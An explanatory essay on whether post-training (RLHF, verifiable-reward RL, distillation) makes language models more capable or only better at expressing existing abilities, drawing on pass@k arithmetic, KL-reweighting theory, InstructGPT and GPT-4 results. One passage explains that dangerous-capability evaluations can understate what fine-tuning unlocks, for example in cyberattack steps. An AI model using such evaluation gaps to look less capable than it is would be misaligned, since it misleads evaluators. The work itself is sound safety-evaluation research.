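# How to Tell Whether Training Makes a Language Model More Capable or Only Better at Expressing What It Can Do

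## The dispute and the training steps it concerns

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict huge amounts of existing text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. They then train the base model further on example answers, human preferences or automatically checked results. All of this later training is called post-training. Test scores usually rise after post-training, and researchers disagree about what the rise means.

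A model might solve a certain maths problem in 2 of 100 attempts before a round of post-training and in 80 of 100 after it. One person might call the trained model smarter because someone who asks it once now usually gets the right answer. The gap widens on tasks with many steps. If a task requires correct answers to ten problems of this difficulty, the trained model succeeds about 11% of the time and the untrained one about once in 10^17 tries. Another person might say that the model could hardly have written two correct solutions before the training unless it already contained the relevant mathematics, so training only made it show more often what it could already do. On this view, even the untrained model could complete the ten-step task if someone checked each step and retried after failures, which would take about 50 attempts a step, or 500 in all.

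Elicitation usually means making a model show, or show more reliably, an ability it already had. Capability creation means enabling it to do something it could not do before in any practical number of attempts. The rise from 2 to 80 does not show which occurred. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that training can produce a large benchmark gain by making correct answers common that the model already produced occasionally. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes the "core question" as whether ever larger amounts of reinforcement learning elicit more of the base model's existing abilities or teach it new ones.

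### Counting attempts

Much of the evidence comes as a number called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The untrained model, with p = 0.02, has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once at k = 1, 18% at k = 10 and about 87% at k = 100. The trained model, with p = 0.8, is already above 99% at k = 3. The gap between them shrinks from 78 percentage points at k = 1 to about 13 at k = 100.

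The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it on an average across problems can be misleading. A model with a 4% chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest also averages 2% on a single attempt, but its average pass@100 is 49%. Two successes in 100 attempts also leave p uncertain. It could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 7%, which puts pass@100 anywhere between about 21% and near certainty. Lucky guesses count as successes too, so blind guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

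### What each training step feeds into the model

Pretraining uses between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert. At every position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training shifts those probabilities towards the token that came next in the text. The model learns facts, languages, proofs and programs this way. Many developers add a stage called mid-training, which continues training on selected material such as code or medical databases and makes the boundary between pretraining and later stages less clear.

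Supervised fine-tuning applies the same token-by-token method to example answers. The model learns to reproduce everything in them, including their approach, facts, layout and tone. What it can gain depends on where the examples come from. It learns little new knowledge from answers that only show the house style, but answers found by a long computer search may contain solutions the base model would never have produced.

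In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, such as two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher than B, the chance is 88%. Developers then train the language model on answers it writes, making high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The new information is therefore a record of what people prefer, applied to answers the model wrote itself.

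Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and rewards the model accordingly. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model in 2025. The check shows which of the model's own attempts succeeded but doesn't supply a worked solution, so at least one attempt has to succeed. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the model made 16 attempts at each question. If 2% of attempts succeed, about 28% of such batches contain at least one correct answer, but if one in a million succeeds, only about one batch in 60,000 does.

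In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, since the player learns who won but not which move lost the game. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a beginner rarely reaches. The company prefers on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades every token of the student's own attempts. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) similarly assigns sparse rewards to models that can explore and find better behaviour, and uses dense teacher signals to compress that behaviour into another model. A student can acquire abilities from its teacher that it did not have before.

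Whether a reward can do as much is harder to settle, and some of the argument draws on information theory. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text carries at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 for most of the run. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds.) A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and it arrives only after a whole solution, which can take a reasoning model more than 10,000 tokens. The reward carries less when the result is predictable, averaging about 0.14 bits per attempt at a 2% success rate and nothing at zero. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that a run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each delivers at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, and that the whole R1-Zero run comes to about 5.3 million bits.

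Getting only a few bits of information per attempt makes learning slow, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can only draw out abilities a model already has. Ord cites DeepMind's game-playing programs, which became superhuman at Go and at Atari games through reinforcement learning, without pretraining on the world's text but with an enormous amount of play. He also warns that his figures are upper limits, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on that last point to explain that reward training works so fast because nearly everything in the reward bears on the task, unlike most of what next-token prediction teaches. It still predicts that the method will fail where the model has to change a great deal, as in learning a language from scratch.

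A more direct test limits the size of the change to the network. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, attached to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much arithmetic, so it is much more likely that training elicited an ability the model already had. However, the problems are easy, and the model family's pretraining data may have included similar ones.

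### Three things inside one score

A test score is a single measure of whether a model has the knowledge or skill, uses it reliably, and puts the answer in a form that the reader or the grading program accepts.

Sometimes a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that could answer questions about its internal documents. No pretrained model had seen them, so a model of any size could only guess until someone trained it on the text. The 2-in-100 case, taken at face value, is instead a problem of reliability, because the model can find a right method but usually doesn't.

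Answer format is easier to overlook. Many maths tests accept an answer only if it is inside a command that draws a box around it, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* lists forgetting the box among the silly reasons why attempts fail. A model that works out the right answer in 80 of 100 attempts but leaves off the box in 78 of those 80 scores 2%. If training teaches it to always include the box, it scores 80%, even though its mathematical ability hasn't changed. Anyone who reads the written solutions will notice this at once, but it can't be detected from the two scores alone.

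Presentation also affects how human readers judge a model. Lambert shows how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produce the fact, but a customer would call only the second output an answer, and so could underrate the base model's knowledge. Readers can also overrate a distilled model, which may pick up its teacher's style and confidence without the accuracy.

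Published baselines for the same model can also differ. Morris and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before further training, scores 76% on GSM8K in one experiment and 88.2% in another, where they took the baseline from other researchers. A difference in prompting or grading could explain a gap of that size. A 13-parameter update trained on harder problems improves on the higher baseline by less than four points.

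Even "having the skill" can mean more than one thing. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes a model that can carry out each step of a solution when asked for that step alone from one that sometimes produces the complete solution. Some of the small models in Qu's experiments executed every step reliably but still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough to get them started. There is some truth both in saying that these models had the skill all along and in saying that they lacked it.

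### Who needs the answer

People who evaluate models for dangerous abilities have the most direct need to know whether training adds capability or only helps a model express it. If a model fails 98 times in 100 at some step of a cyberattack, but a few days of fine-tuning by a customer would raise it to 80 successes in 100, the low score is a poor guide to what the model could do once customers have access to it. Laboratories discussing limits on capability have a related problem, because one proposal, a cap on pretraining loss, limits the base model but does not determine how much later training can add.

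The question also comes up in a dispute among AI safety researchers over whether work on RLHF makes AI safer or just more powerful. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defended it in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His best argument is that researchers have to build the simple solution before they can learn how it fails. More ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same methods for learning from costly human judgements. In response to the worry that RLHF speeds up AI, he thought it mattered little commercially at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate the models for longer and change would come more abruptly once they found out what the models could do.

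Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which had appeared about two months earlier. One commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and brought roughly $10 billion of investment into AI. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more generally that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because developers build faster when they can understand and steer what they are building.

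Christiano answered by comparing two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, tuned by supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF. He judged the difference modest and attributed ChatGPT's success to its chat format, its easy access and a public that had not noticed how good models had become. Others in the thread added that both models were built on a newer base model than GPT-3, so anyone comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3 was crediting RLHF with improvements from pretraining. This is a serious flaw in the critic's comparison. In the critic's favor, another commenter argued that RLHF might prevent many bad answers even if it did little to improve good ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by the bad ones. A gain in reliability alone could then have large financial effects. By the end, the two sides were arguing about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development.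 Christiano guessed that withholding it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while his critic guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by eight to sixteen weeks.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* recommends what the critics complain about. An alignment tax is the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system do what people intend. The post argues that the tax can be negative and gives RLHF as an early example, since GPT-4 is both better behaved and more useful than its base model. It argues that companies will adopt safer methods without being pushed if those methods also make better products. The post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic finding that models below about 10 billion parameters did have an alignment tax. One reply was that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing here, because a model that ignores instructions is neither.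 According to this reply, there would be a real tax if the base model occasionally showed great competence, given the right prompt and some luck, while the tuned model reliably produced novice work. Pass@k at large k could reveal such a loss, which single-attempt scores would hide.

Of the two main arguments about RLHF, only Christiano's argument about an overhang depends on RLHF eliciting abilities rather than creating them. People can underestimate an ability only if the model already has it, and if RLHF created the ability, holding RLHF back would hold the ability back too. The critics' argument about investment applies either way, because customers pay for a model that answers properly, whichever stage of training the ability came from.

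## Theoretical definitions of a new capability

The obvious test for a new capability is whether the base model could ever have produced the behaviour. Every language model passes that test for every behaviour. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so it gives every string a probability above zero too. Even a program that picks tokens at random from a list of 100,000 has one chance in 10^250 of writing any given 50-token answer, and nobody would credit it with knowing the answer. (Sampling software often cuts off the least likely tokens, which does make some strings impossible, but a user can change that setting without touching the model.)

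Experiments also can't prove that a model never succeeds. After 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, comes from a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of failures. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million failures in a row. A usable definition therefore needs a budget, meaning a number of attempts after which people agree to stop looking.

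A definition also needs to specify which strings count as the same behaviour. A model that gives each token of a particular 1,000-token solution a 90% chance will write that exact solution less than once in 10^45 attempts, although it may solve the problem every time in slightly different words. The definition should therefore use the total probability of a class of responses, such as all correct solutions or all solutions that use a certain method. The choice of class can change whether a capability counts as new. For example, a model that already solves a problem by trial and error and then learns to solve it with algebra has gained a capability if the class is algebraic solutions, but not if it is all correct solutions.

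### Accessible support

Li and Liu define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and optimization. In their account, elicitation changes how often behaviours in this set appear, while capability creation enlarges the set. They sort behaviours into four regimes.

Some behaviours, such as following a simple instruction or keeping to a format, are already common in the model's output. Training on example answers and training with rewards have much the same effect on these behaviours, since both make the model produce them more consistently.

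Other behaviours are rare but reachable, meaning that they seldom appear in a single attempt but do appear across many samples, like the correct answers to the 2-in-100 maths problem. Li and Liu object to a common comparison in which reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on ordinary example answers. The reward program picked out rare successes, while the example answers didn't contain any, so a fairer comparison would use fine-tuning on samples that the same program had selected.

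A long proof, or a program that works only when several parts are in place, may require a chain of unlikely steps. Ordinary sampling nearly always goes wrong before the end. To reach a solution, developers have to change how the model generates its attempts, for example with a search that keeps several partial solutions, rewards for useful intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information.

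Finally, some behaviours cannot be learned from either examples or rewards, because no example answer shows them and none of the model's attempts come close enough to be rewarded. New data, more pretraining or a different architecture might still make them learnable.

Li and Liu define this last regime by a base probability of exactly zero, which by their own argument a language model almost never assigns, so in practice it is the far end of the previous regime. They do not offer a single way of measuring accessible support, because its boundary moves with the decoding method, the checker and the budget. A laboratory can find a solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, but a student with a laptop cannot. The drawback is that two teams can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts, though they can trace the disagreement to a number.

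Li and Liu respond to the view that reinforcement learning creates abilities by crediting the whole system around the reward, including search and interaction. But reinforcement learning is hard to separate from search, because a training run is itself a kind of search. Suppose a solution needs two unusual moves, each of which the base model makes once in 1,000 attempts. The full solution then appears once in a million attempts. If the training set also contains easier problems that need only the first move, the model can learn to make that move reliably, and the full solution then appears once in 1,000 attempts. Each round of training only makes a reachable behaviour more common, but together the rounds make reachable a solution that was far outside any ordinary sampling budget at the start.

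What a training run can find depends on which solutions appear in its attempts. According to *MInTRL* (2026), a method for correcting a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, training with a limited number of attempts behaves as if solutions below some probability earned no reward. But if the model gives each corrected token a probability of at least ν, then N corrections can expose solutions up to (1/ν)^N times less likely, which is a factor of a million for ν = 0.01 and N = 3. Whatever supplies the corrections deserves part of the credit for solutions found this way.

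### What a reward does to the base model's probabilities

The idea that training "reweights" existing behaviour has an exact form. Take a single prompt. Let y be a complete response, p₀(y) the base model's probability of writing it, q(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. With a penalty for moving away from the base model, as in RLHF, training looks for the q that maximizes

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p₀(y)],

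where both sums run over all responses and log is the natural logarithm. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(q ‖ p₀), which measures how far q has moved from p₀. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the price of moving.

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

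−β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The values p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*), where q*(y) is proportional to p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β). Training can't change Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest, which happens when q equals q*.

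Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an ordinary Bayesian update. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward is treated as evidence that makes some responses more plausible than others. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to human preferences and to automatic checks, which differ only in the source of R.

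Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.001, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by e^5, or about 148. Their weight becomes 0.148 against 0.999 for wrong answers, so their share is about 13%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000, and the share is about 96%. The score has risen from 0.1% to 96%, but the correct solutions keep the same probabilities relative to one another. A large jump in score can therefore come from reweighting alone. The jump can also look sudden, because the share passes 50% at a β of about 0.145 and most of the rise happens in a narrow band around that value.

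The same arithmetic works for much rarer answers. A solution with a base probability of one in a million reaches only 2% at β = 0.1, but 99.8% at β = 0.05. With a small enough β, the formula can raise any nonzero probability to near certainty.

However, the formula describes the best possible result, not what a training run will achieve. A run that never samples the one-in-a-million solution cannot learn that it earns a reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL* also notes that practical algorithms only approximate the objective. Some developers leave the penalty out of the objective. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal result then puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. The base model's probabilities do not affect that ideal result, only what the run is likely to find.

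A more basic problem with using the formula to show that training only elicits is that almost any change in a model fits it. If q(y) is the trained model's probability for each response, setting R(y) = β log[q(y)/p₀(y)] makes the formula reproduce those probabilities exactly. Li and Liu do essentially this to bring supervised fine-tuning into the same framework. The formula fits an assistant that learns a company's secret documents from scratch just as well as it fits one that learns to put a box around its answers. Calling a gain "reweighting" therefore rules out very little by itself. The useful information is how small p₀ was for the class of responses that became common.

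### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the model completes the task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million attempts. Training then raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, so it completes the task with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. Does the model have a new capability?

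One answer is no, by the same argument as for the ten maths problems. If someone checked each step, the untrained model would finish in about 40 tries. The gain is also limited, because a task that includes one step the model can't do at all will stay unsolved, however reliable the other 19 become.

The other answer is that almost everything people call an ability consists of simpler steps done reliably. A pianist who plays each bar correctly only half the time can't play the sonata. Running a model a million times is also not a realistic alternative to one good run. Even if someone could afford the runs, they would have to find the one correct result among a million, and for many tasks, such as a long piece of research, there is no easy way to check each result.

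Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend the second answer and set numerical thresholds for it. They count a model as incapable of a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit that 128 straight failures would support, and as capable if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. In their example, training raises a model's success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%. Its chance of completing all five rises from 0.24% to about 17%, so it moves from incapable to capable. They describe the training as amplifying the model's ability at single steps and, as a result, creating a capability at the level of the whole task.

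The lower threshold counts too many gains as the creation of a new capability. At a success rate of 0.24%, 128 attempts would produce at least one correct solution about 27% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would do so 91% of the time. Even a model that succeeds twice in 100 attempts falls below the threshold and counts as incapable. Li and Liu would call both cases rare but reachable. This objection doesn't apply to the 20-step task, because one success would take a million runs, more than any ordinary budget covers.

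To test the mechanism, Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems, including a simplified code machine with three rotors that add letters together. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate on these improved problems was about 60%. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that practice on single steps can produce large gains on longer tasks, but weaker evidence that training created a new capability, since a model with a 2% success rate could still fail 128 times in a row. Some single-step skills also got worse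 with training, especially in the Llama and Gemma models.

Multiplying per-step success rates may not predict how often a model completes real tasks. If a model gets all 20 steps right on half the problems and none on the rest, its average per step is 50%, but it completes half of the tasks, far more than multiplication would predict. Models can also notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Anyone arguing from per-step reliability therefore has to measure the completion of whole tasks as well.

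Under the definition that uses a practical budget, the 20-step gain counts as capability creation for the whole task and elicitation for each step. Both descriptions can be true, as long as people say whether they mean the task or the steps. The disagreement about names matters only when someone draws a conclusion from one description that holds only for the other. For example, someone might conclude that a model must be harmless because training taught it no new steps.

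### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with human abilities. A sleeping violinist still has the ability to play the violin, and someone who hits a bullseye by accident may not be good at darts. Under a traditional conditional analysis, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, a person can do something if they would do it were they to try.

In a version of the conditional account adapted to language models, a model is able to do a task if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt and sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is directed at the task. "Directed at" replaces "trying" and doesn't imply that the model has intentions. To test whether output is directed at a task, someone can alter the request. The output should change if the altered part matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. A model instructed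 to reply "12" to everything gets 5 + 7 right, but it also answers 12 to 5 + 8, so it isn't adding.

This account correctly implies that the random-token program has no abilities, because nothing in its output depends on the question. Reciting a memorized test answer doesn't count as an ability either, since the answer won't change correctly when the numbers in the question do. But a chatbot that refuses to write an insult may still be able to write one, and RLHF may have changed only how often it tries.

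On the conditional account, whether the model could already solve the 2-in-100 maths problem depends on how it failed the other 98 times. If it usually started writing more exam questions instead, and a better prompt would keep it on the problem and let it succeed, then it had the ability and training elicited it. If it made a proper attempt all 100 times and got lost in 98 of them under every prompt anyone could find, then it lacked the ability. The same test applies to the answer that rises from 0.1% to 96%. Li and Liu would call that elicitation because 1,000 attempts could find the answer, but the conditional account requires reliable success, so one hit in 1,000 counts as luck unless better conditions make it dependable.

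With 20 steps, whether the untrained model already had the ability depends on which conditions are fair. The model fails in a single unaided run but succeeds with a checker at every step. If it can check its own steps, it makes sense to say it already had the ability. If an expert checks them, the ability belongs to the model and the expert together. One workable convention is to count whatever stays fixed across all the model's evaluations as part of the model, and to treat everything else as conditions. Evaluators must still choose which conditions are fair, but this convention requires them to state what help they allowed.

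The main weakness of the account is the word "some". No one can try every possible prompt, so any conclusion that a model lacks an ability is provisional. The word "never" caused the same problem. A small amount of fine-tuning can substitute for trying every prompt. If very little training makes a model succeed reliably, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

### Predictions

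Elicitation and creation predict different results in four kinds of experiment, although none of the differences is perfectly clean.

**Repeated sampling.** If training only elicits existing capabilities, the base model should solve nearly the same problems as the trained model when given enough attempts. Qu expects the success rate to then rise a lot at low k (few attempts) but change little at high k (many attempts). If the model instead learns to combine steps it couldn't combine before, Qu expects the rate to rise at both. In the 20-step task, the untrained model has only a 0.1% chance of success even with 1,000 attempts, while the trained model succeeds in 82% of single attempts.

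According to the formula, when correct answers receive more reward than wrong ones, ideal reweighting raises the chance of success on every problem the base model has any chance of solving. The trained model should therefore not fall behind the base model at any k. If it falls behind at high k, training has reduced its chance of success on some problems, so the result doesn't prove pure reweighting. Wang and colleagues suggest that training pushes success towards certainty on some problems and makes it less likely on others. A run could do this and also create a capability elsewhere, so researchers need to measure success rates on each problem and read some of the solutions to weed out lucky guesses.

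A model that fails every attempt at a set of test problems may still succeed often enough on the training problems for reinforcement learning to work. In one of Qu's experiments, a small Gemma model failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, but reinforcement learning then raised its success rate on them to 48%. This was possible because the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to reward.

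**Training on little data.** Elicitation should need few examples, because they only have to show the model which of its abilities to use. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this idea measurable by estimating how much generally useful information the model takes from the data. They add up the model's prediction error, in bits, on each training answer before the model learns from it, then subtract the error the trained model would make on the same number of new answers.

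A small example shows how the two cases differ. A test covers 100 unrelated facts, each with four possible answers, and each model retains every example after seeing it once. One model has already learned all the facts but not which of four lettering schemes the test uses. Its first example reveals the scheme, which supplies 2 bits, and later examples add nothing, so the average falls from 2 bits per example to 0.2 after ten. Another model has learned none of the facts and has 200 bits to learn. Its first example helps with only one question in 100, so the average starts at 0.02 bits per example, rises to about 0.6 after about 180 examples, and then declines.

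Donoway and colleagues predict the same pattern in real models, with a steady fall for elicitation and an early rise for teaching. They report that models that had first learned multiplication in a different notation showed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern, and needed 10 to 100 times less information. Learning an answer format can produce an early dip that hides the rise, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning.

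**Transfer to new tasks.** An elicited habit, such as checking one's work, should also help in other subjects the base model knows, but not in subjects it doesn't know. A newly created skill should help on unfamiliar problems that need it, including ones the base model failed on every attempt the budget allowed. If a gain disappears when the numbers in a problem change, the model has probably memorized answers.

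The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment transferred well from single operations to longer problems, but the two sides can still disagree about whether to call that a new capability. Failed transfer can also mislead. Some of Qu's models were trained on one of two operations only within longer sequences. After 300 such sequences, they could sometimes use the operation there but scored near zero when asked for it alone, so a test of the isolated operation would have missed what they could do.

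**Change inside the network.** If training only elicits a capability, the computation behind the right answer should already exist in the base model and a small adjustment should bring it out, whereas creating a capability should require a new computation. Looking for these computations is also the best hope for a stricter test than one based on a budget. A network that adds numbers has a tiny probability of printing a word instead of a number, but its procedure for adding would never produce that word. If researchers could identify the procedures a model has learned, they could separate the outputs those procedures can produce from the ones that appear only by accident.

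The size of the update is a poor substitute for that kind of understanding. A tiny update, such as the 13-parameter one, can't store many new facts, but it could still raise the success rate from one in a million to 82 in 100 by making every step more reliable.

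## Human preference compared with objective test scores

A simpler kind of evidence needs no access to the network's internals. Researchers ask people whether they prefer a model's answers from before or after a training step, and give both versions a test with fixed answers, such as a multiple-choice exam. If people like the trained version much more but its test scores haven't moved, the training probably changed how the model presents its answers and not how many it gets right. If both preference and test scores rise, the trained model gets more answers right, but the comparison can't show whether training added a new ability or drew out one the model already had.

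### InstructGPT and the fall in benchmark scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of models made by applying RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 at three sizes. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. Contractors then compared the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

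Human labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although GPT-3 had the higher test scores. In the table, HellaSwag requires the model to choose the most likely continuation of a paragraph, SQuADv2 and DROP require it to answer questions about a passage, and the last column is translation from French. The prompts contained no solved examples, and all scores are out of 100.

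| Model | HellaSwag | SQuADv2 | DROP | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | 78.1 | 64.3 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3B | 55.2 | 45.5 | 14.7 | 25.8 |
| 175B, RLHF without pretraining text | 74.3 | 43.7 | 13.1 | 24.2 |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 80.7 | 59.9 | 15.2 | 34.3 |

The small model won mostly because it did what the prompt asked, which GPT-3 often didn't do. It can't have won on breadth of knowledge. The improvement went beyond polish, though, since on tasks such as summarizing a given text, contractors found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

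A good prompt recovered much of the difference without any training. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. When GPT-3 used the best prefix, InstructGPT's share of preferences fell from 85% to 71%. On the scale that reward models use, where σ turns a score difference into a probability, InstructGPT's advantage fell by about half, from about 1.7 points to 0.9.

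When Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF alone, the model's SQuADv2 score fell by about 20 points and its DROP score fell by half, as the third row of the table shows. They called this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which produced the model in the last row. Contractors liked the two versions about equally, so their ratings alone would not have revealed that one scored 16 points higher on SQuADv2.

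Some of the fall may come from wording. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", the answer is correct but scores only 40% because it has nine extra words. When the prompt included solved examples, which show the model what form to use, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8) and nearly did on DROP (33.3 against 35.3), so it had lost little of the underlying ability. The version without pretraining text still trailed GPT-3 by 18 points on SQuADv2, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

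The tests also cover a small part of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores for a much stronger model. On 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, with AP Chemistry gaining 13 points and AP Microeconomics losing 13. Many of the exams are short, so the average is more reliable than any single score. On the AMC 12, a 25-question maths contest, a rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers.

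The prompt makes this comparison fairer than most. It showed the model five solved problems, each with an explanation followed by the answer letter. After the model wrote its own explanation, the software prompted it separately for the letter, so a base model couldn't lose marks for rambling. The flat average is therefore good evidence that RLHF added little of the knowledge or skill that these exams measure. OpenAI did not extend the comparison to essay questions, because its method of collecting essays probably favours a model that follows instructions.

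Post-training did change other measures. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model was much better. The base model may already have stored both the myths and the corrections, and post-training may have taught it which to give. However, OpenAI had not checked the post-training data for the test's questions, so the model may have seen them. Post-training also made calibration worse. The base model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right, but the post-trained model's did not, so in that respect it expressed less of what it could do.

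OpenAI reports that people preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. The two models also differ in pretraining, so comparing this figure with the exam result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

The flat exam average from 2023 does not hold for every model and test. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gives scores for Llama3-8B after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. On GSM8K, a school-level maths test, the effect of RLHF depended on the prompt. Accuracy fell slightly, from 12.2% to 11.0%, when the model had to answer at once, but rose from 54.8% to 73.9% when it could write out its working.

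### Models that imitate ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT cheaply by training small open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way, using up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

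The researchers say this surprised them at first, and then they ran the tests. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models also did no better than their base models on a general knowledge exam and a coding test.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA before imitation training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explains the difference between two reinforcement learning methods in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but gets the content completely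 wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice the errors.

Training on more imitation data barely changed human ratings, while using larger base models raised both ratings and test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that modest fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it gained in pretraining. This conclusion is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

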